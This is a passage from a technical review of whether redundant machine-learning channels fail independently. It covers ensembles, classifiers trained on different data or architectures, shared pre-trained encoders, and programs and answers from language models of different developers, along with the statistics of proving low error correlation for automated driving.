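The last two tasks have only two possible answers, so their figures are exact. The MNIST network is the most accurate in the table, and adding a second channel improves on it by at most a factor of 1.5. If failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100.

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* describes an early experiment of this kind, though its networks differed in more than the seed. Two MNIST classifiers with the same architecture and training images, but which stored intermediate results at different precision, got 0.42% and 0.49% of the test images wrong. A comparator would have flagged a disagreement on 0.46% of images, almost exactly the average error rate, but would have missed another 0.21% on which both gave the same wrong digit.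 The paper also reports that changing the order of the training data had no effect on the output. That is hard to reconcile with Summers and Dinneen's results, unless the test compared overall accuracy and not individual answers.

### Why disagreement matches error, and when it does not

Jiang and colleagues proved that two networks trained with different seeds disagree, on average, as often as a single network is wrong, provided that the networks, taken together, are well calibrated. Suppose that a share c of all trained networks outputs "obstacle" for each image in a certain group. The networks are calibrated if a share c of those images really contains an obstacle. The true answer then behaves, in effect, like the output of one more randomly trained network. Two random networks disagree on such an image with probability 2c(1 − c). A single random network misses an obstacle with probability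 c(1 − c) and reports a false one with probability (1 − c)c, so its total probability of error is also 2c(1 − c).

If 95% of seeds agree on the answer for each image in a group and the seeds are calibrated, that answer is wrong for 5% of the group. On those images θ is 0.95, so a redundant system that takes a majority vote among many seeds would almost always be wrong.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) criticised Jiang and colleagues' result in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They showed that it follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration, and that checking calibration on new data requires the correct answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged the second problem in their final version. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration gets worse on inputs where the networks disagree more, so the estimate is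 least reliable where an engineer would most want to use it.

Disagreement can also stop matching error when the kind of input changes. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others. For pre-trained networks, disagreement stayed close to error in most cases, but not when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

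In Zhou and colleagues' BoolQ results, the fine-tuned models were wrong on 15.0% of questions but disagreed on only 5.2%. An engineer who took disagreement as an estimate of error would underestimate the error rate by a factor of almost three. When one model was wrong, the other was also wrong 83% of the time. All of the models started from the same pre-trained network, which probably explains much of the overlap. Underestimating error is the more dangerous mistake in a redundant system, because low disagreement caused by shared errors looks like good performance.

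### What seed ensembles are good for

Machine-learning engineers have a different reason to train several seeds. Averaging the networks' scores into a single prediction, an arrangement called a deep ensemble, reliably improves accuracy. In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiments, averaging two networks raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, going from two to four added another 0.9, and going from four to eight added another 0.4. If the gains kept halving, the total improvement would level off at about 3.6 points, and the ensemble would still misclassify more than 6% of the images.

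Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, give a formula for this limit in a simplified mathematical model. Let S be the expected squared error of one network, and C the expected product of two networks' errors on the same input. The expected squared error of an average of E networks is

C + (S − C)/E

Averaging reduces the part of the error that differs between networks but not the shared part, C, which corresponds to q in the analysis of coincident failure.

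The remaining gains can be substantial. Yang and colleagues found that an ensemble of four language models typically gave the correct next token (a word or word fragment) a probability about 17% higher than did a single model twice as wide that used the same amount of computation. Kim and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens and found that three smaller models, averaged, did better than the estimated best result for a single model of any size.

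Ensembles also tend to give better uncertainty estimates, because single networks are usually overconfident and averaging moderates their scores. But a redundant system with two or three channels may not get the full benefit. Jiang and colleagues found that a calibration error based on the networks' votes fell from 0.45 with two networks to 0.28 with five and 0.10 with a hundred.

Other researchers doubt that several networks are necessary. Wang and Wang cite many comparisons in which enlarging one network improved results about as much as using an ensemble. They also cite Abe and colleagues (2022), who concluded that diversity among an ensemble's members did not account for its better uncertainty estimates or robustness. Wang and Wang, however, argue that ensembles and larger networks improve for different reasons. The clear advantages of ensembles in Kim's and Yang's experiments came from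 training repeatedly on limited data, and may not hold when fresh data are plentiful.

Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. A designer can therefore get most of an ensemble's accuracy gain from one channel, but there is then no second channel to catch its mistakes. Better accuracy is useful because it lowers p, but that benefit is separate from independent failure.

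Averaging can remove a safeguard, because a system that acts on the averaged score alone gives an answer even when the networks disagree, whereas a comparator would let it abstain. Neither averaging nor comparison helps with errors that both networks share. Reducing those errors requires a second channel that tends to fail on different inputs, which a new seed does not provide because it leaves θ unchanged.

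## Different training data, architecture and viewpoint: an experiment with paired image classifiers

A designer can try to make a second channel fail on different inputs by training it on other data, giving it another architecture or showing it the scene from another viewpoint. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic tried all three in an early experiment with small image classifiers, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021). They did so because proving by direct testing that an automated car is safer than a human driver takes an impractical amount of data, and two channels that failed independently would need far less.

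### Eight ways to pair two networks

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on handwritten letters in 26 classes from EMNIST and on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair could each have the same or different training data, architecture and initializer, which is the rule for drawing the random starting weights. The researchers ran each of the eight resulting configurations ten times.

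The researchers varied the data by splitting the training images into two sets with no image in common. They varied the architecture by adding a third layer of image filters to a network that had two. One initializer drew the starting weights from a uniform distribution, and the other drew them from a normal distribution. Networks with the same data, architecture and initializer were still not identical, because training involved different random draws.

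Changing the architecture or the initializer had almost no effect on the error correlation. In the four configurations with shared training data, the correlation was 0.71 on EMNIST and 0.73 or 0.74 on CIFAR-10. In the four with disjoint data, it was 0.57 or 0.58 on EMNIST and 0.65 or 0.66 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average for each group of four, and its last column is calculated from the formula for coincident failure, q = p² + ρp(1 − p).

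| Images | Training data | Error correlation | One network wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Shared | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| EMNIST | Disjoint | 0.58 | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared | 0.74 | 27.8% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Disjoint | 0.65 | 33.8% | 26.1% |

Statistical tests rejected independence between the two networks' failures in all eight configurations. Training the networks on disjoint data lowered the correlation between their failures, but they failed together about as often on EMNIST and more often on CIFAR-10.

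Error correlation can fall simply because each channel makes more mistakes of its own. Suppose two identical networks are wrong on the same 5% of inputs, so their correlation is 1. If each then also errs at random on a tenth of the remaining inputs, the correlation drops to 0.31, but the share of inputs on which both are wrong rises to almost 6%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) also found that pairing language models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly reduced the joint errors. A designer should therefore compare pairs by their joint error rate, q, rather than their correlation, ρ.

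On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 72% in pairs with shared training data to 66% in disjoint pairs, while repeated runs of one configuration varied by less than a percentage point. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on only half of the data to keep the comparison fair. If so, both groups should be equally accurate, because a network's accuracy cannot depend on which images the other network in its pair received. The most likely explanation is that the networks with shared data trained on the full set. In that case, some of the drop in correlation may come from having less data rather than different data. Testing pairs trained on the same half would separate the two effects.

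### Why two samples from one source have the same gaps

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons why a trained model gets a particular input wrong. Sometimes the training data support the right answer and only an unlucky seed leads to the wrong one, so training again can help. In other cases the data contain nothing that would lead to the right answer, so nearly every seed fails. Their example is a rare group of people that happens to be missing from the sample.

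Disjoint training samples should help when rare cases are missing from the data, but less than one might expect. Suppose that one photograph in 10,000 shows a pedestrian in a wheelchair, and that a network misses such pedestrians unless it has trained on at least one. A sample of n photographs contains none with probability (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is about 37% for n = 10,000. Two separate samples of that size both lack one with probability 0.37², or about 14%. A single network trained on all 20,000 photographs has the same 14% chance of lacking an example, because (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ squared is (1 − 0.0001)²ⁿ. Splitting the data therefore doesn't raise the chance that at least one network has trained on the rare case, but it does raise the chance that only one has, in which case the two networks disagree when such a pedestrian appears.

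A case that occurs once in a million photographs is missing from one channel's sample of 10,000 with probability 99%, and from both channels' samples with probability 98%. If the photographers worked only in dry weather, neither sample will show rain, however the pictures are divided. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ(x) now averages over random training samples as well as random seeds, but it still varies from input to input, and this variation makes the channels fail together.

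Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing joint failures on a particular rare input requires more data, however the learner uses it. But they also cite a result that, averaged over all inputs, two models trained on separate halves of the data fail together slightly less often than the known limit for one ordinary model trained on all of it.

Gaps of this kind can affect many networks at once. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Li used 20 classifiers to find the hardest way of assigning eight backgrounds to eight kinds of object, then tested that assignment on other classifiers. Pasting alone barely changed the accuracy of 14 of these. On new photographs, those 14 got 43.7% right with the hard assignment, compared with 50.3% with a random one. Most of the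 drop came from aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea.

For the classifiers used to choose the backgrounds, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 percentage points lower in front of a building than against plain grey, but only 4 points lower against clouds. This is probably because photographs of aeroplanes usually have sky behind them, whoever takes them, though Li did not examine the training data. The classifiers included several quite different architectures, so a new design would not necessarily remove the weakness, and neither would training on a second sample of ordinary photographs.

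Labels are another shared source of error. The same annotators may label two disjoint training sets, following the same instructions and making the same mistakes. Wrong labels in the test set can also make correct answers look like shared failures. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most confident group, the error correlation was 0.99 or 1.0, even with disjoint training data, compared with about 0.25 in the least confident group. Wrong test labels may explain the high correlation. If the labels in the most confident group are correct, these errors are particularly dangerous, because the channels agree and a rule that abstains on low confidence would let them through.

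### Bigger differences in architecture

Adding one layer is a small change, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks with very different designs. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared seven object detectors in a driving simulator. For each pair, they measured coverage, the average share of detections that at least one of the two got right, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. Pairs from YOLO, a family of similar detectors, covered 84% to 85%. The best pair combined two different designs, FCOS and SSD, and covered 93%, so it had about half as many joint errors as the YOLO pairs.

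The best pair also disagreed more than the YOLO pairs. Both of its detectors were right on only 68% of detections, compared with about 75% to 77% for the YOLO pairs. Exactly one was right about a quarter of the time, compared with about a tenth for the YOLO pairs. Coverage is what an ideal voter would achieve, but a real system has to decide which detector to trust and may gain much less without a good rule for doing so.

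Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, also found that design matters. On CIFAR-10, the errors of two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of simpler networks and decision-tree models. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because they used 500 test images and models they had deliberately not optimised. Their correlation measure is also not directly comparable with Pearson's.

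No architecture can recover information that the input lacks. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier, from classical statistical methods to recent neural networks, to identify land cover in an aerial image from the spectrum of light at each pixel. Across five seeds, all ten misclassified the same 1,156 of 39,191 test pixels. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pixel would be expected, even if each classifier had been wrong 30% of the time. In one set of runs, 83% of the wrong answers on the pixels that every classifier misclassified confused the same two classes. Faghih and colleagues attribute this to the two classes' similar spectra, which a different sensor might separate but a different network probably would not.

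### Channels that share a pre-trained network

The small networks of 2021 started from random weights. Many vision systems now start from a pre-trained network, called an encoder, and add a smaller part for their specific task. Two suppliers may collect their own data but build on the same encoder.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured how much this matters in medical imaging. Their models outline organs, polyps or tumours, and each outline gets a Dice score from 0 to 1 for its overlap with the true region. The researchers took 17 public encoders, left their weights unchanged, and trained a small output layer on each with four seeds. They then correlated the scores of pairs of models across test cases. The ranges below cover five tasks.

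| What the two models share | Correlation of their scores |
|---|---|
| The same encoder weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| The encoder's family, but not its weights | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.19 to 0.65 |

These correlations are of quality, not errors, but they support the same conclusion. Pre-training seems to matter separately from architecture. Five encoders of broadly the same design but with different pre-training had correlations of 0.24 to 0.78, well below those of models with identical encoder weights. Architecture also had a separate effect. When Choi and colleagues trained two designs from random weights, models of the same design correlated more strongly than models of different designs, by 0.13 on one task and 0.32 on another.

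To express the benefit of redundancy, Choi and colleagues calculate an effective number of models. If M models have failures with average correlation ρ, this number is

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

which is M for uncorrelated failures and 1 for identical ones. They counted roughly the worst third of all results as failures. By that measure, four models with four different encoders were worth between 1.6 and 2.9 independent ones, depending on the task. The threshold is generous, and the figures may differ for rarer and more serious failures.

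Fine-tuning the encoders on the task did not reliably help. On one task, outlining the cup of the optic nerve, it raised the average correlation between mostly different encoders from 0.31 to 0.58 or 0.66, depending on the training settings, and the effective number of models fell from 2.4 to about 1.7. The models started from different weights but all trained on the same task images, which may have made their answers more similar.

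Separate training data had only a small effect here too. Choi and colleagues trained models for the same task on five overlapping selections of the images. The models' scores correlated at 0.83 when the selection was the same and 0.76 when it differed, and five models trained on the five selections were worth only 1.3 independent ones. Systems that look separate can also be linked through their labels. Two released systems for outlining abdominal organs were almost interchangeable on CT scans, where three models were worth 1.07 independent ones. The developers of one system had used labels made partly with the help of the other, but both systems also belong to the same family of methods, which could also explain the similarity.

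### Training networks not to share mistakes

Instead of hoping that two networks will turn out different, engineers can train them to be different. Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks together and added a second term to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Whenever one network chose a wrong answer, the term penalised the other for giving that same answer a high probability r. The penalty was

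−log(1 − r)

which is 2.3 when r is 0.9 but only about 0.1 when r is 0.1. They averaged it over the training images and multiplied it by a weight λ, so that a larger λ put more pressure on the networks to differ.

The penalty applies only when both networks give the same wrong answer, not whenever both are wrong. If one network reads an "a" as an "o", the other can avoid the penalty by reading it as a "q". Different wrong answers are still useful in a system with a comparator, because the disagreement exposes the error.

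On EMNIST, a λ of about 7.5 worked best. It lowered the correlation to about 0.5, made the individual networks slightly less accurate, and raised the pair's joint accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. Gottschalk and colleagues define joint accuracy in two ways. The 93.5% figure equals the share of letters that at least one network should get right, given the individual accuracy and a correlation of 0.71. If joint accuracy has that meaning here, the share of letters that both networks got wrong fell from 6.5% to a little over 5.5%.

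Raising λ to 200 brought the correlation below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. In a group of five networks with λ at 100, individual accuracies ranged from 39% to 91%, and at least three of the five were right on only 64% of letters, compared with 92% after ordinary training. If five networks with 91% accuracy failed independently, a majority would be right on 99.4% of letters. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising the correlation directly, which produced negative correlations but improved the group's performance less than the first penalty did.

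Later work suggests that larger networks can have this problem too. Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abe and colleagues, which found that encouraging diversity can reduce the gains from a deep ensemble. Training can reduce a penalty on shared errors by making one network err differently from the other, which is easier than making it correct where the other fails.

Many newer methods start from a pre-trained network, according to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026). One of them trains several small classifiers on top of a single fixed network and forces them to rely on different features. Otherwise, such classifiers tend to give similar answers, since they receive the same features, labels and training objective. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) proposes an added loss that encourages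 them to differ on unfamiliar inputs. This may help recognise such inputs with little computation, but it is a weak basis for redundancy, because none of the classifiers can use information that the shared network discards.

Fine-tuned networks lose diversity when they start from the same weights. Kwok and colleagues tried to restore some of it by disturbing the weights before fine-tuning. Networks that differed more usually formed better ensembles, but not in the case of vision transformers on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the photograph collection.

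### Five views of the same digit

In their last experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks, each on a different view of the same handwritten digits. They used 3D-MNIST, in which each digit is a cloud of points in space. They rotated every digit to five fixed angles and flattened each view into an ordinary image.

The average error correlation was about 0.24, far lower than in any of the paired configurations. The networks were also much less accurate, at 70% to 82%, partly because a digit seen from the side is hard to read. Some of the low correlation therefore comes from extra errors that each network makes because of its own poor view.

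The different views still helped on 3D-MNIST, where adding up the scores of all five networks gave 89% accuracy, compared with an average of 75% for one network. On EMNIST, where all five networks saw the same image, adding up the scores raised accuracy only from about 91% to 92%. Errors on 3D-MNIST were still correlated enough to make majority voting less accurate. At least three networks were right on 82% of digits, compared with the 90% expected from independent errors. Adding the penalty for shared mistakes brought no further gain.

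Gottschalk and colleagues did not compare the five networks with a single network that receives all five views. Such a network might be just as accurate, in which case the gain would come from the extra information rather than the separate channels.

Viewpoints on a real vehicle would differ much less than those in this experiment. Nagao and Machida placed five simulated cameras 30 centimetres apart and ran the same detector on each image. Coverage rose from 81% with one camera to 85% with two and 90% with five. Adding a second detector of a different design to a single camera also gave 90%. Cameras so close together are exposed to the same fog and glare, and a detector that has never learned to recognise an object will miss it from every angle. Radar and lidar change the input much more because they do not rely on ordinary light.

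### The cost of proving low correlation

The testing problem that motivated Gottschalk and colleagues starts from the fatality rate of human drivers, which in Germany in 2019 was about one road death per 250 million kilometres. Suppose the acceptable rate of fatal accidents is r per kilometre. A test of N kilometres without a fatal accident shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r if (1 − r)ᴺ is at most 0.05, which requires N to be at least about 3/r.

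In the most favourable case considered, an automated car must be ten times safer than a human driver, and perception errors are allowed to cause half of the remaining deaths. The limit is one fatal perception failure in 5 billion kilometres, and testing against it takes 15 billion kilometres. With one labelled camera image every ten metres, that is 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output at the time.

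If a system has two independent channels and fails only when both fail, each channel needs a failure rate of √r, or about one in 71,000 kilometres. Testing both then takes 52 million images, nearly 29,000 times fewer than a single-channel system would need. With three independent channels, the figure drops to 1.5 million.

Even a slight correlation between the channels removes most of the reduction in testing. A second channel can improve safety by a factor of at most 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so with ρ = 0.01 the system is at most 100 times safer than one channel. Testing would still take at least 15 billion images, or 37 billion with a separate test set for each channel. At 0.58, about the lowest correlation in the paired experiments without the added penalty, the second channel reduces the number of test images by a factor of 1.7, but using separate test sets would increase it by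 a larger factor.

The calculation counts a channel as failed if it fails anywhere within a kilometre, so it treats failures at different moments in the same kilometre as coincident. Counting each image as a separate trial would make the benefit of independence ten times larger, but would not help correlated channels.

Second, the system works whenever either channel is right, for example by braking if either one reports a pedestrian. Under this rule, a false alarm from either channel also makes the car brake. Third, the correlation of 0.58 comes from networks that were wrong on a tenth of their inputs. The correlation between failures that occur once in 71,000 kilometres could be lower or higher. It could be higher because a very good network's remaining errors may be mostly on inputs that are hard for any network.

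An engineer could try to measure the correlation ρ and show that it is low enough. To get most of the benefit of independence, ρ must be no larger than about √r. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate the necessary sample size N with Fisher's transformation, which treats a function of the measured correlation as normally distributed with a standard error of about 1/√N. This error must be a fraction of √r, so N must be between about 3/r and 14/r, depending on the confidence required, which is as much data as testing the whole system directly would take.

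The normal approximation is rough for such rare events. If the channels are independent, they fail together with probability r, so a sample of 3/r to 14/r trials contains only about 3 to 14 coincident failures. Counts that small vary unevenly around their average, so it is safer to calculate directly with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. A correlation of √r would double the expected number of coincident failures. To rule that out with 95% confidence, a typical test would need about six coincident failures, which takes about 6/r trials. This is twice the number given by the normal approximation, which makes the problem slightly worse.

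The conclusion would be much the same with another statistical method. Low correlation matters only because it makes coincident failures rare, and directly measuring the rate of an event that occurs once in 5 billion kilometres requires billions of kilometres of data. An engineer with that much data could count how often both channels failed and would not need the correlation. A convincing case for independence therefore also needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how each sensor works and what makes it fail.

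Finding evidence against independence requires much less data. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 were enough to reject independence for every pair that Gottschalk and colleagues trained. Li's search for difficult backgrounds needed only a few thousand photographs to find weaknesses that many classifiers share, though such a search does not measure how often those scenes occur on the road.

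## Language models from different developers: shared errors in answers and in programs

When one team trains several networks, it usually collects the data, chooses the labels and writes the training program for all of them. Separate companies do each of these things differently. Language models, which generate text and program code, are a good test of whether these differences are enough to make networks fail independently, because many companies build them for the same tasks and researchers can give them all the same questions.

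### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write programs, run them and correct its own mistakes. In June 2026, Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's anti-missile specification to five agent systems: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode. The agents used 23 models, and each model wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal.

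That should have given 69 programs, but twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed, and four gave a wrong result in the 200-case acceptance test. The researchers ran the other 48 on the same million random inputs. Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs.

| Language | Programs accepted | Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | Inputs on which two or more failed |
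|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 of 23 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 of 23 | 5 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 of 23 | 3 | 419 |
| All | 48 of 69 | 115 | 429 |

Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for each language (424 to 426 coincident failures, where 6 to 57 were expected), but they support the same conclusion.

The number 419 appears three times because nearly all the coincident failures come from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs sometimes reported that the points did not fit when they did. The Rust programs failed only on these two conditions, so this mistake must account for their 419 coincident failures.

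Ron and colleagues then tried a majority vote in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and the share with no failures rose from 56% of programs to 68% of groups.

Most of this threefold gain came from outvoting a single bad program. The worst program accounts for 218 of the 387 failures, and no other program shared enough of its mistakes to form a wrong majority with it. Voting reduced failures from the circle mistake much less. The published figures fit a group of 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote fails on those inputs if at least two of its three programs belong to this group, as in 5,406 combinations, or 31%. A program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of belonging to the group, so voting is only slightly safer than picking one program. Without the worst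 program, the same calculation gives an average of 173 failures for one program and 136 for a vote of three.

Using different agent systems made little difference. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same system, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems and 55% of pairs in different languages. None of the eleven accepted programs from Codex failed, so an engineer who happened to choose one would have gained nothing from a vote on these inputs.

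### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

These results come from one specification with one dominant mistake. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026) ran a much broader study, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three kinds of prompt (a plain request, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution). As in the 1986 experiment, they admitted only programs that passed a few basic tests.

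Their main measure, redundancy effectiveness, is the fraction of the gain expected from independent failures that a majority vote actually achieves. A program or a vote counts as correct on a problem only if it passes every test. Suppose that three programs each fail one of 20 tests, so that none is correct alone. If their failures were independent, a majority would pass any one test with probability

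0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

and all 20 tests with probability 0.993²⁰, or about 0.86. Ten such groups of three would then produce about 8.6 correct votes. If only four votes are correct, because in the other six groups two programs fail the same test, the effectiveness is 4/8.6, or about 0.46.

The real figures were similar. On average, a single program was correct 88% of the time, a vote of three programs 90% and a vote of five 91%. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five. The table shows how effectiveness depended on whether the programs in a vote shared a model, language or type of prompt.

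| Factor | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The choice of model had the largest effect, and the prompt had almost none. For all twelve models, adding programs from other models helped more than adding programs from the same model. The best pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pair was correct 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

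Nogueira and colleagues also scored how far the failures of two faulty programs overlapped. Their score equals the error correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. On ordinary inputs the average score was 2.04, which is a correlation of about 0.7 if all ten ordinary tests count. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the score rose to 3.39, and they concluded that failures become more alike under difficult conditions. However, there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and more tests raise the score even if the correlation stays the same. The correlation itself rose only modestly, to a little under 0.8.

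Programs that fail on different tests can still share a mistake. On one problem about whether cells in a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. Yet most took the same shortcut: they used overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored how the cells were arranged. A voter would benefit from the different failure patterns on these tests, but might not on other inputs.

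### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions allow comparisons among far more models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
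|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, a comparator would therefore have missed 60% of the questions that both models got wrong.

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only leaderboard that reported it. Models of similar size also agreed more. Separately, when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed more often on questions they both got wrong, by 5 points on HuggingFace and 13.5 on Helm.

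Models from different companies do not always fail independently, either. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If an engineer used these two as independent channels, comparing their answers would reveal almost none of the errors on such questions.

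Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed rate of agreement and c_exp is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Suppose that two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 of the questions, or about 65%. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is about 0.57, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

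Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar. This seems to confirm Kim and colleagues' result, but both studies used data from the same HuggingFace leaderboard, so they are not fully independent. Separate data from Helm also support the result.

### Whether better models share more errors

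Some results from 2026 do not fit this trend. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming problems, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The overlap score was 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 2.40 for two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested twelve models on common-sense questions with a misleading detail. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. Some of the similarity may come from a shared developer, because the weaker group included two versions of DeepSeek V4.

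The type of task may explain the difference. On one programming problem, 254 faulty programs were too slow for large inputs, and four models had written 209 of them. The strongest models never made this mistake. Because they avoid such common, simple errors, their remaining errors may be more unusual. A multiple-choice question, by contrast, has only a few wrong options, and one is often more tempting than the rest.

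Strong models can all fail on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. Systems with three or more channels can have the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their channels fail together, so an engineer has to count those failures directly.

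A pair of better models may be safer than a pair of weaker ones, even where the better models agree more often on their wrong answers. Suppose that two weak models are both wrong on 25% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 40% of those. A comparator misses errors on 10% of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on only 5% and agree on 70% of those, it misses errors on 3.5%. The trend reduces a pair's relative advantage over a single model, but it does not make the pair less reliable.

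### What could cause the shared errors

As with image labels, some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer test sets inherit wrong answers from older ones. MMLU-Pro, one of the question sets Goel and colleagues used, is among the affected newer sets. Faulty keys could produce part of the trend with accuracy. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and the models answer those questions correctly. Those questions would make up a tenth of the recorded errors for a model with a 30% error rate, but half for a model with a 6% error rate.

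Faulty answer keys cannot explain all the errors that models share, because some can be detected without a key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that up to 37% of the statements accepted by two models were false. The contradictions alone give a lower limit of 11%, because they do not include cases in which both models consistently choose the wrong statement.

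Models could also share errors because some questions are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct and used how much they disagreed to measure difficulty. Nine models from seven families had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to only about 2.2 independent models. Shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty reduced the correlation to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the overlap, although a question that is easy for people can still be hard for language models.

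The models also tended to make the same kind of mistake. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of the wrong answers to those questions, the models reported a contradiction that most people did not see. This looks more like a shared tendency than a result of the questions being hard. Goel and colleagues likewise found that similarity between models was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, rising only slightly among the hardest.

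*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) avoids answer keys by using 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But the paper defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), which is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that were hard for anyone to predict.

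Ron and colleagues attribute most of the program errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis gives this only limited support. They found that the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and that different readings gave different answers in borderline cases because of the tolerance in the supplied comparison function. But 419 of the 429 coincident failures came from a geometry error in checking whether the points fit inside a circle, and 30 of the 48 programs appear to have handled that condition correctly.

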